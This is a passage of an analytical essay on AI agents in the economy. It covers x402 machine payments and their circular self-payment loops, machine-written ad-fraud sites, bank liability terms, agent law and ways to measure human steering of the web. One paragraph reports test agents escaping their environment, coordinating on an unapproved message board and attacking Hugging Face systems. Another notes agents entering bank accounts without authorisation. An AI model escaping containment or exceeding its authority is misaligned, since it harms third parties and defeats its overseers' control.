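Programs can also pay one another for data, computing power or the use of a tool. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced a method for this, x402, in May 2025. A program requests something from a server, which returns a price. The program then signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and no person has to approve the purchase. The payment is often less than a cent. A company known as a facilitator records it on a blockchain, a public ledger, and covers the network's fee.

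*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports an optimistic analysis by the data company Chainalysis. Programs had made only about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase developed, by mid-2025, and more than 138 million just over a year later. The median time before a new wallet (an account that holds a program's money) made its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets receive more money within 30 days, which Chainalysis takes to mean that developers are funding continuing work.

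Wallets that pass the same money around in a circle would also spend quickly and need frequent refills. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore traced 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. It grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or a telltale pattern in their addresses, and checked whether each payment left its group.

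| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a fully closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that was not fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group that the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Ling and colleagues call only the first kind fictitious. The second might include a platform's internal bookkeeping for real customers. At most $20.3 million of the payments could therefore have been real trade. But of the money that left the identified groups, only $187,861 demonstrably reached a seller listed in x402's main catalogue. Private sellers would not appear there, so the amount of real trade could be anywhere between these two figures.

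Three wallets made about 27 million of the fictitious payments by paying themselves. They began in mid-November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another on 28 November, which strongly suggests that one operator switched them off. An operator can gain from such payments even if nobody buys anything, because public rankings list services by their number of payments and the prices of some cryptocurrencies depend partly on how busy a service appears.

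Such payments cost operators very little because the facilitators cover the network's fees. Wallets in a group that advertises as lnpay made 31.6 million payments to a central wallet, which returned 98.3% of the money to its source. The group lost $6,917, or about one dollar for every 4,600 payments. Ling and colleagues put lnpay in the second row of the table and do not claim it had no real business.

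In more recent data, Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that one wallet on Base had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second. At that rate, the wallet made roughly four-fifths of the payments Bitquery counted on Base in August. On Polygon, another blockchain, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others.

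The wallet on Base may not be part of a loop. It paid 183,820 different prices, which could mean it was paying for metered use of some service, and the address it paid passed on almost none of the money. Bitquery's $2.6 billion also has very little to do with agents. Nearly nine-tenths of it went through one service that uses the same kind of payment to move money between blockchains.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) estimates how much of the money paid through x402 comes from AI agents. He found $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. After he removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two wallets, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of AI agents. The tests may miss some agents, since one that keeps buying the same thing looks like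 an ordinary script. But even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the $20 million in agent orders that Stripe recorded between Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

A small part of this market is real. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August and that few of July's sellers received any payment that month. But about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still trading. Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying advertised services were much busier at some times of day, while those in closed groups paid at almost the same rate around the clock. The daily pattern in payments to advertised services suggests that people were using the software that made them.

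### Machine-written sites with machine visitors

A language model could write a website that only programs visit, and the site could still earn money from advertisers. In the earlier example, a program that loaded the shoe guide 50,000 times would earn the site's owner $1,000. If a model wrote the guide for $5 a month and the program cost $20, the owner would keep $975. Nobody would read the guide, and its income would not depend on runners' interest in shoes.

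This is click fraud with a machine-written page attached. The page's owner started it and gains from it. The advertiser pays, and can do so only because it sells things to people elsewhere. If it spends $1,000 on ads that bring human visitors who buy 100 pairs of shoes, each sale costs it $10 in advertising. If it spends another $1,000 on visits from programs that buy nothing, the cost per sale rises to $20, which eventually gives it a reason to investigate.

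The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because successful fraud is hard to measure. The 32 machine-written link sites that He and Govindan found are similar. They existed mainly to influence search rankings, though their customers presumably wanted human visitors.

### Permeable and sealed economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare these cases. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy is *permeable* to the extent that it and the human economy affect each other. A completely *impermeable* one would be sealed off in both directions. The paper also distinguishes economies built intentionally from those that emerge as a side effect of many people using agents.

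The researchers expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge unless somebody intervenes. They write that a fully permeable one would, in practice, be the same as agents taking part in the existing economy. They see advantages in partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, because these would make it harder for a crisis inside to spread. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices thought to have been caused by automated trading programs. But they also argue that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", since agents must eventually exchange something with people to be worth running.

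The table applies their distinction to the four cases. Not all of these are really markets, so the fit is loose.

| Case | Origin | How people affected it | How it affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book about flies | Emerged from two separate rules | Hardly at all, until a seller reset the price | Hardly at all |
| Moltbook | Built intentionally | Owners wrote instructions and prompted posts | It drew news coverage, speculation and a buyer |
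| Closed x402 groups | Built intentionally by their operators | Operators switched them on and off, and facilitators set the fees | They inflated the count of agent payments |
| Sites with machine visitors | Built intentionally | Advertisers set the budgets | They took advertisers' money |

Ling and colleagues found four x402 groups whose central wallets handled $779,489 in total and sent none of it outside the group. The groups still depended on facilitators to pay the network's fees, and they probably existed because someone hoped the numbers would impress people.

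Decoupling would be most dangerous in a market that strongly affects people while they have little effect on it. A single scale from permeable to sealed can hide that combination, so it helps to consider the two directions separately. The two pricing programs set the book's price without regard to what readers wanted, but they did little harm because readers could ignore the price. In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs affected people's savings faster than people could respond.

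### How closed loops begin and end

Closed loops form easily because their parts are cheap and common. Two reasonable pricing rules or a few wallets are enough to create one. Stopping a loop requires someone to pay attention or make it more expensive to run. The book's price spiral ended when a seller noticed it. On Moltbook, the four accounts that had written 32% of comments fell to 0.5% of activity after the site intervened.

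Cost seems to have mattered more for x402. The main facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and the largest and longest drop in payments in the study followed. Payments averaged about 145,500 a day from January to June, roughly a tenth of December's rate. Some operators were winding down their wallets at the same time, so Ling and colleagues can't separate the two causes. Adams (2026) reports in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* that by September x402's volume had fallen 93% since the start of the year. Chainalysis's total kept rising, but it is cumulative and so can't show a decline.

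A rough calculation shows what a small charge can do. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network's fees came to about $355,600 for all 136.7 million payments, or 0.26 cents each. The lnpay group started with $10,000, which it could use again and again because others covered those fees. If it had paid them itself, the money would have run out after fewer than 4 million payments:

$10,000 ÷ $0.0026 ≈ 3.8 million

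It made 31.6 million. To continue past that point, the group would have needed new money from its operator or from customers.

None of these loops covered its own running costs without money from outside. Some still lasted a long time. Wallets in the fictitious x402 category were active for a median of 220 days in a study that covered only 280, but facilitators were paying their fees. A loop that covers its costs by selling something useful to people is no longer closed, because it would lose its income if they stopped buying. An AI system that owned enough assets could run without outside income for a while, but none of these cases involved one.

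The sample probably makes closed loops look more short-lived than they are, since people write about the ones they notice, such as the one that priced a book at $23.7 million. Two pricing programs that kept a pair of running shoes $3 too expensive could continue for years, and buyers would have no reason to suspect a loop.

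## What ties AI agents' activity to the people they act for?

Closed loops like the book's price spiral look like curiosities to anyone who thinks AI agents will stay tied to the people they act for. A sceptic about decoupling can point to five such ties:

1. A person or an organisation starts the agent's task.
2. The money belongs to them, and payment systems require their authorisation.
3. The law treats the agent's act as theirs.
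4. People consume the goods in the end, so demand for machine services derives from human demand.
5. People can stop using an agent that serves them badly.

The sceptic concludes that agents' activity will keep following what people want, even if people hardly look at it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI in general in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to spread over decades, because organisations change slowly, and more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. They also think badly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be worth deploying.

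### Starting the task

Perplexity's Assistant, an agent built into the company's Comet browser, depends closely on its user. When someone asks it to find an item on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. A US appeals court found in August 2026 that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

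But whoever starts a task may not control what follows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation that found more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. OpenAI had started all of these agents but meant them to stay inside the test.

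Personal agents may also act independently of their users' instructions. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) reports that sources at several banks described agents doing this. But banks have an interest in making outside agents sound unruly, and an agent that fills the gaps in a vague request can appear to act on its own.

The sceptic can fairly reply that people treat such episodes as failures and try to prevent the next one. But this reply relies on people noticing the failure and responding to it much more than on their having started the task.

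### Authorising the payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets shops and banks check that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. It uses *mandates*, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. The customer's device signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the device signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

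If a customer is present when her agent shops for shoes, she signs a *cart mandate*, which lists the exact pair and the price. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance. It might allow one pair of wide running shoes for at most $100, before the end of April. A separate *payment mandate* shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

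The intent mandate records what the user permitted, which can differ a good deal from what she wanted. If the agent spends $140 on hiking boots, the mandate shows that she never authorised the purchase, but if it buys a $95 pair that pinches, the mandate shows that she did.

Spending limits have the same weakness, since they cap the loss without guiding the agent's choice. Stripe's Link and ChatGPT Wallet ask her to approve each purchase, which lets her judge it herself but takes some of the time she hoped to save.

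An agent that logs in with its user's password needs no mandate. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were entering US bank accounts and that banks including Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan were rushing to contain the risk. Experts in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* say that banks built their defences for human customers and still have no settled way to confirm that an agent has authority to act.

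### Contracts that nobody reads

US law allowed programs to make contracts long before AI shopping agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms.

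So if the runner's agent orders a pair of shoes through a shop's computers at three in the morning, she can be bound to pay for them. According to the Act's official comments, a program is a tool, its user is generally responsible for the results, and the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using it.

This ties the purchase to the runner, but only by removing any requirement that someone know about the purchase. A valid contract therefore isn't evidence that a person was paying attention.

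Section 14 also leaves the hard cases to the general law of contract. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The drafters of the 1999 Act foresaw that AI might let programs act autonomously, but they left the courts to decide how the Act should apply.

### Who is visiting Amazon?

The central question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* is whether an agent's visit to a website is the user's visit or the AI company's. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon Store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's AI assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

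Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs. Writing in July, Pattison and colleagues saw this double standard of permission forming.

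The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's device and never contact Amazon's computers directly. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, and compared the Assistant to an ordinary browser, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

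The decision supports the sceptic, but it depends on where the agent runs. Google-Agent runs on Google's machines, so a court might well decide that Google is the visitor when that agent opens a shop's page. Retail Insight Network notes that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and did not set out broader principles for AI agents.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Banks have been telling customers that they are responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. Under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the detailed terms, under which the bank does not monitor agents' transactions, even when someone has manipulated an agent's inputs. Customers must also keep evidence that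 they revoked an agent's access, and they remain responsible until they notify the bank.

Citi has adopted similar terms. According to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), the bank attributes everything an authorised agent does to the customer, even if somebody hacks the agent. The article also names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens.

Federal rules often limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50. But CBA, a trade group for consumer banks, says this protection may not apply to transfers made by agents. People who give their card or password to somebody else may have to pay for transactions they never intended, and the same could be true of people who give it to an agent. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks are treating customers unfairly.

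All of this determines who loses the money, but it doesn't show who made the choice. The sceptic's best reply is that a customer who bears the loss has a reason to supervise her agent. But she usually can't inspect how the agent works. The company that built it could prevent many more errors than she could, and it has less reason to do so if its customers pay for them.

*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of a US Senate bill by Senator Mark Warner (Warner, 2026), would put more responsibility on those companies. It would give people the right to appoint an agent on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The agent could do what its user may do there, within limits that the user sets and can revoke. It would have to keep records for the user, and it could not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's "reasonable expectations". Nobody could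 waive these duties by contract.

That standard requires more than an AP2 mandate does. An agent could buy shoes that meet every condition the runner signed and still make a purchase she could not reasonably have expected.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not specify when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. It also does not cover agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does. The bill is still in committee and will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January.

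### Does human demand set the amount of activity?

Shahidi and colleagues describe demand for AI agents as *derived demand*, meaning that people want an agent only because it helps them get something else. In their example, someone shopping for a gas grill wants the grill, not the experience of watching an agent compile a price list. Demand for the services the agent uses is derived in the same way. If people lost interest in grills, the agents, databases and servers involved in buying them would lose that business.

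However, human demand at the end of a chain does not determine how much happens along the way. Shahidi and colleagues note that many firms now receive several times as many job applications as in previous years, because applying has become so cheap. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 500 jobs:

10 applications each: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000, or 20 per job

100 applications each, with agents: 1,000 × 100 = 100,000, or 200 per job

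Employers may then need their own agents to read the applications. At most 500 people get jobs in either case. Real people want all of those jobs, but the tenfold growth in activity does not come from a change in what people want.

The sceptic can reply that people created such wasteful competition long before AI, and that whoever pays for it has a reason to limit it. Employers could, for example, charge applicants a small fee or cap the number of applications. But each applicant gains by sending more applications as long as the others do, so the waste can last until someone changes the rules for everybody.

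### Leaving a bad agent

People who notice that their agent serves them badly can switch to another. Participants in Anthropic's trading experiment rated a weaker agent's deals as highly as a stronger one's, so dissatisfied users may be too rare to put much pressure on an agent's maker.

Users don't all have to notice, however. If reviewers test agents and publish the results, many users can benefit from the attention of a few. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, and to have their current agents interview and test possible replacements. They also warn that developers may game the benchmarks.

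Changing agents also takes some effort, because a new agent would have to learn the runner's size, budget and dislikes, which the old one may have picked up over years. One aim of the AI AGENT Act is to let people change agents freely without losing access to platforms, according to Senator Warner's office (*AI AGENT Act*, 2026).

Competition also works less well when someone other than the user pays. Muse is free, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes. Meta therefore has a reason to want the agent to buy something, even when the user would be better off buying nothing.

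### Could agents carry people's wishes better than clicks?

In a more positive version of the sceptic's argument, agents give people more influence over markets than they have now. Shahidi and colleagues base this version on transaction costs, which the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 help explain why firms exist. These are the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply.

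For example, the runner might save $12 by asking eight shops for a better price, but it would take her an hour. She doesn't bother, and none of the shops learns that its price put her off. If it costs only a few cents to have an agent ask, all eight can find out. She already wanted cheaper shoes, but telling the shops herself would have taken too much attention.

An instruction can also be more informative than a click. A click on a shoe page shows that something there interested the shopper, while "wide, under $100, no leather" specifies what she is looking for. Agents may also help people discover what they want. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that notices a home buyer prefers houses with large windows near parks and asks about it.

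The gains could be largest for people buying from more experienced sellers. A family may buy a house once in ten years from someone who sells houses every week. Pattison and colleagues add that agents could challenge unfair charges, or find people with the same complaint and help them organise. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that agents could help people get past dark patterns, designs that push users towards choices they didn't intend.

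Most of this is a forecast, though Shahidi and colleagues cite a large study which found that job seekers can have better outcomes when an AI interviews them, and another which found that software help with written applications significantly increased hiring. Neither study tested an agent that makes choices on a user's behalf, and a product's position on the page can sway a shopping agent's choice. An agent that helps each user can also leave users as a group no better off, as the flood of job applications shows.

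### Ownership without attention

All five ties can hold even when the activity has almost nothing to do with what people want. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while processing 212 customer orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

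Knight had started the program, which traded with the firm's own money. The regulator held the firm responsible and made it pay a $12 million penalty. The 212 orders came from real customers, and Knight could switch the program off. But none of this made the program trade as anyone wanted until people found the fault. Ordinary investors can now delegate trading too. American Banker reports that the brokerage Robinhood launched agentic trading in May 2026.

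Index funds also separate ownership from attention, though more slowly and usually without harm. Someone who puts $10,000 into a fund that follows the 500 largest American companies owns a small part of each, although she may never have heard of most of them. If she dislikes one of the companies, the fund still holds it. She can change how much money the fund has by buying or selling her share, but she can't choose how the fund divides it.

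An index fund can ignore the merits of individual companies because other investors study them, and their trades set the prices that the fund follows. A shopping agent that picks the best-reviewed shoes similarly depends on people who tried shoes and wrote reviews. Delegating may work well for each shopper, but it would work less well if everyone delegated and nobody wrote reviews.

A person can steer a delegated task without watching it constantly. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term *virtual control* for the influence of someone who doesn't intervene but would if things went wrong. For example, a cowboy can let his cattle wander while they are heading the right way, as long as he would see them turn and could catch up with them.

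By that standard, an unwatched delegation counts as steering if somebody would notice a change in what the principal wants, or a failure to serve it, and this would lead to a correction before much harm was done. The person who notices could be an auditor or a reviewer rather than the principal. A right to revoke the delegation is not enough by itself to meet the standard.

### Three unwatched delegations

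A standing order for a $60 gym membership passes this test, though with a delay. The program has no discretion, so only the member's desire to go can change. The payment appears on each bank statement. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lets customers cancel the next recurring transfer or the whole series if they ask in time.

Even so, people are slow to act. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that monthly members of American health clubs let an average of 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and their cancellation, which cost them $187 each in fees. The members did eventually cancel, and the fixed payment limited the cost of the delay.

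A household agent with a monthly budget of $400 for groceries and supplies is a mixed case. The family will taste bad coffee and complain, but probably nobody will notice if the agent pays 8% too much by favouring one shop, which would cost the family $32 a month, or $384 a year. The budget also limits the family's losses between checks to $1,200 if they look at the record every three months.

So the family influences the quality of its coffee but has little effect on prices it never compares. The records that the AI AGENT Act would require could help, but only if somebody reads them. If the agent reported unusual changes, such as a new brand or a 5% price rise, the family could influence much more of what it buys with a few minutes of attention a month.

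A firm's agent that hires other agents is the hardest case. Suppose a shoe company gives its agent $5,000 to find out what runners want, and the agent hires others, which hire others in turn. If each handover preserves an important requirement, such as talking to real runners, with a probability of 90%, the chance that it survives five handovers is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The company sees only the final report, which may look convincing even if the last agents in the chain used a language model to make up the runners. The company still owns the money and may be liable for what the agents do. It can dismiss its own agent, but the others may already have been paid and may keep working.

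Human subcontractors also lose information, but they sometimes ask questions or refuse an order that makes no sense. Agents could do the same if their makers trained them to, and the company could require every agent in the chain to report back and to stop when told. The draft AI AGENT Act would require an agent to get the user's specific and revocable permission before passing its authority to another company's AI, and the second agent would have the same duties as the first. But the bill applies to agents that act for users of large platforms, so it would probably not cover most of the agents in the shoe company's chain.

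## What measurements would show that human attention no longer steers the web?

The most popular figures on the machine-facing web measure machine activity. Programs make about 65% of the page requests that Cloudflare sees, AI writes or helps write between a third and a half of new English-language pages, and agents account for about 0.2% of online spending. All three shares could rise a lot while people stayed in charge. For example, runners' agents could read many machine-written pages about wide shoes and then order the pairs the runners would have picked themselves.

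People can also lose influence without the numbers changing. For example, agents might place 1,000 shoe orders a month both before and after an update, even though the old version asked buyers about width and the new one buys whatever is in the top row.

To test whether the web still responds to what people want, a researcher needs a record of what happened after a change in those wants or in how they reach publishers and sellers.

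### A formula for steering

The formula below is an illustration, not an established measure. It assumes that people can influence publishers in two ways: directly, by visiting pages themselves, and indirectly, by asking for things that make machines read pages. It has three terms:

- α (alpha) is how strongly output responds to direct human attention. If 10% more human visits to pages about wide shoes lead publishers to write 8% more about them, α is 0.8.
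- β (beta) is how strongly output responds to machine reading, measured in the same way.
- γ (gamma) is how strongly machine reading responds to what people ask for. If people ask assistants 10% more questions about wide shoes and machines read 9% more pages about them, γ is 0.9.

Now let interest in wide shoes grow, so that people's own visits and their questions to assistants both rise by 10%. The visits raise output by α × 10%. The questions raise machine reading by γ × 10%, which raises output by another β × γ × 10%. Dividing the total by 10% gives:

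human steering = α + βγ

The table shows three invented cases.

| Case | α | β | γ | Human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the reading that matters to publishers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Machines do most of it and follow people's requests closely | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Machines do most of it and follow people's requests loosely | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.41 |

In the second case, publishers respond to human visits only a quarter as strongly as in the first, but people still steer the web because machines pass on nearly all of what people ask for. In the third case, people have about half as much influence, although the share of requests that come from bots could be exactly the same as in the second.

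With α at 0.2 and β at 0.7, machines need a γ of about 0.86 to match the first case:

(0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.86

β is worth tracking even when γ is high, because publishers can still be affected by changes that nobody asked for. If an AI company reschedules its crawlers and machine reading of shoe pages rises by 10%, output rises by 1% in the first case and by 7% in the other two. The second web follows people slightly better than the first, but it is also much more sensitive to one company's technical decisions.

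The formula also doesn't measure whether people's visits and questions reflect their own values. A site that tempts people into clicks they regret could have a very high α. An assistant could change what people ask for, and if it talked a runner into wanting expensive shoes and then found them as asked, γ would be high. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, points out that someone can act effectively on values that are not authentically their own, for example because of manipulation.

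### Estimating the three terms

A sudden change in demand gives the most direct estimate of total steering. Suppose a famous athlete praises wide shoes and interest in them rises by 10%. If publishers then write 4% more about them than they otherwise would have, steering is about 0.4. The measure of interest has to include questions to assistants, because search and visit counts would miss a growing share of it. Writers may also be reacting to the athlete rather than to their readers, a problem that complicated the study of new Wikipedia articles and bursts of traffic.

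To estimate α separately, researchers need human visits to change while people's interest stays the same. Google's AI Overviews had roughly this effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia comparison is a good model. It found that English articles lost about 5% of their search visits relative to German ones. If editing of the English articles had also fallen by 1% relative to the German ones, α would be about 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Researchers would still have to check that a rise in machine reading had not kept editing from falling further.

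Companies' launch dates can serve the same purpose. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to people without accounts on 5 February 2025. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses that date to study how households without accounts changed their conventional searches. Because OpenAI chose the date, it is less likely to coincide with a change in what a particular household wanted. The study also compares households that started using ChatGPT regularly with households that started later.

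Estimating β requires the opposite situation, in which machine reading changes for reasons unrelated to people's interests. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers creates such a change on its own site. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared publishers' traffic in the 12 weeks before they blocked crawlers with the six weeks after, and found that blocking reduced it. Before May 2024, the decline was mostly in direct visits, while visits from search engines stayed about the same. Perhaps fewer people went to a newspaper's site because assistants had stopped mentioning it. To estimate β, a study would have to track what these publishers wrote as well as their traffic, and account for the fact that publishers choose when to block.

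Outages are useful because they stop some machines and leave others running. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other disruptions at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with the activity of trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. These bots trade for quick profits, for example by buying a currency on one exchange and selling it at a higher price on another. The blockchain records both new bots and their trades, so Wu could tell whether an outage affected the writing of bots or their use.

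On the day of an eight-hour AI service disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading software fell by about a third. It was about as low two days later, then rebounded. Bots that were already running traded as usual, and the same group's releases of non-trading software didn't change. Wu concludes that developers rely on AI to write the bots but the bots don't need it to trade. The evidence is indirect because the blockchain doesn't record which operators used which AI service.

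The same method could give a rough idea of γ. If an assistant breaks down while its company's crawlers keep working, the reading that stops was for people waiting for answers. The reading that continues might still follow people's interests over several months, if the company sends its crawlers to pages on popular subjects, so continued activity during an outage is weak evidence of decoupling. Wu's trading bots, for example, kept running without AI but were still making money for their owners.

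A better estimate of γ would compare the number of questions people ask about each subject every week with the number of pages machines read about it. Outages are too short to reveal much about β on most of the web. A developer with a bot ready for final testing would notice an eight-hour outage, but a publisher is unlikely to change its plans for shoe guides because of one.

### Why bought-in traffic figures are not enough

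Most researchers can't see websites' own visitor records, so many buy estimates from companies such as Similarweb and Semrush. In *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) checked Similarweb's figures for 7,791 popular websites around two search-engine outages in May 2024. Visits from Google should have dropped on 1 May and visits from Bing on 23 May, but neither drop was clearly visible in the figures.

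One possible reason is smoothing, in which a company blends new data with a website's past traffic to make its estimates fluctuate less. If it gives the past a weight of 80%, a real fall of 50% in visits appears as a fall of only 10%. If a publisher responded to the real fall by writing 5% less, the true α would be 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1, but the company's estimates would give 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. In this example, smoothing makes human steering look five times as strong as it is.

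Companies may also use one source of traffic to estimate another. Suppose an outage costs a website 50,000 visits from Google, and Bing gains 10,000 of them. If half of the Bing estimate comes from Bing's own data, and the other half assumes that Bing's visits change by half as much as Google's, the reported change for Bing is:

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−50,000) = −7,500

Bing's gain has turned into a loss. The weights in this example are invented, and outsiders can't check the real ones because the companies' models are secret. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore advise against using such data to estimate causal effects, but consider it more suitable for describing and comparing websites. The study of publishers that blocked crawlers used both companies' estimates, but also used Comscore's records of what a panel of people browsed.

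### More code, but no more use

Software is one of the best places to compare what machines help produce with what people use, because public records cover both. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks later.

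The AI tools fell into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by about 180%, but their effect on finished software was much smaller.

| What the researchers counted | Combined effect of the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times as many |
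| Commits | 2.8 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since AI tools often write longer code than necessary. But longer code doesn't explain why releases grew so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the changes and decide what to release. They applied the same method to two tools without AI and found much smaller effects, which suggests the pattern isn't just a result of comparing developers at a busy time.

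The gap between commits and releases probably exists because people are still checking the work, so it is not a sign that they have lost control. The researchers expect it to narrow as AI takes over more of the later steps, so a narrower gap could mean better tools, less human checking, or both.

The gap between the supply of new software and its use is more worrying. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in Google Play. It has changed little on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces. If the number of new apps rises by 50% and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets a third less use.

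People might still benefit if the extra apps served unusual needs that existing apps ignored. Demirer and colleagues found little support for this, because the share of new apps with almost no users has risen. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find them, and the data aren't yet enough to tell which. The researchers measured use by downloads or number of ratings, and the marketplaces they studied leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

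Either way, the apps resemble the shoelace guides, which are so cheap to produce that a publisher can leave them online unread. Somebody wanted to make each app, so the decoupling is not complete. But a developer who spent an afternoon on an app has less reason to respond when nobody downloads it than one who spent a year. The same may be happening with books. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined.

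Useful work may also lose the attention that supported it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that programmers increasingly use free software through AI tools. Maintainers often benefit from direct contact with users, so they may get less in return even if more people use their work, and download counts would not show that loss.

### Proposals for measuring human influence

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category distinct from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people create. For politics, one of their suggestions is tracking how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

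Several of these measures have the same weakness as the bot share. For example, AI could produce a large part of GDP while making what people asked for. Unsupervised spending is more informative because it leaves out purchases that a person checked, but a family that never inspects its grocery agent's choices may still like the groceries. Counting only widely consumed content is also better than counting all new pages, because it excludes pages that nobody reads. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

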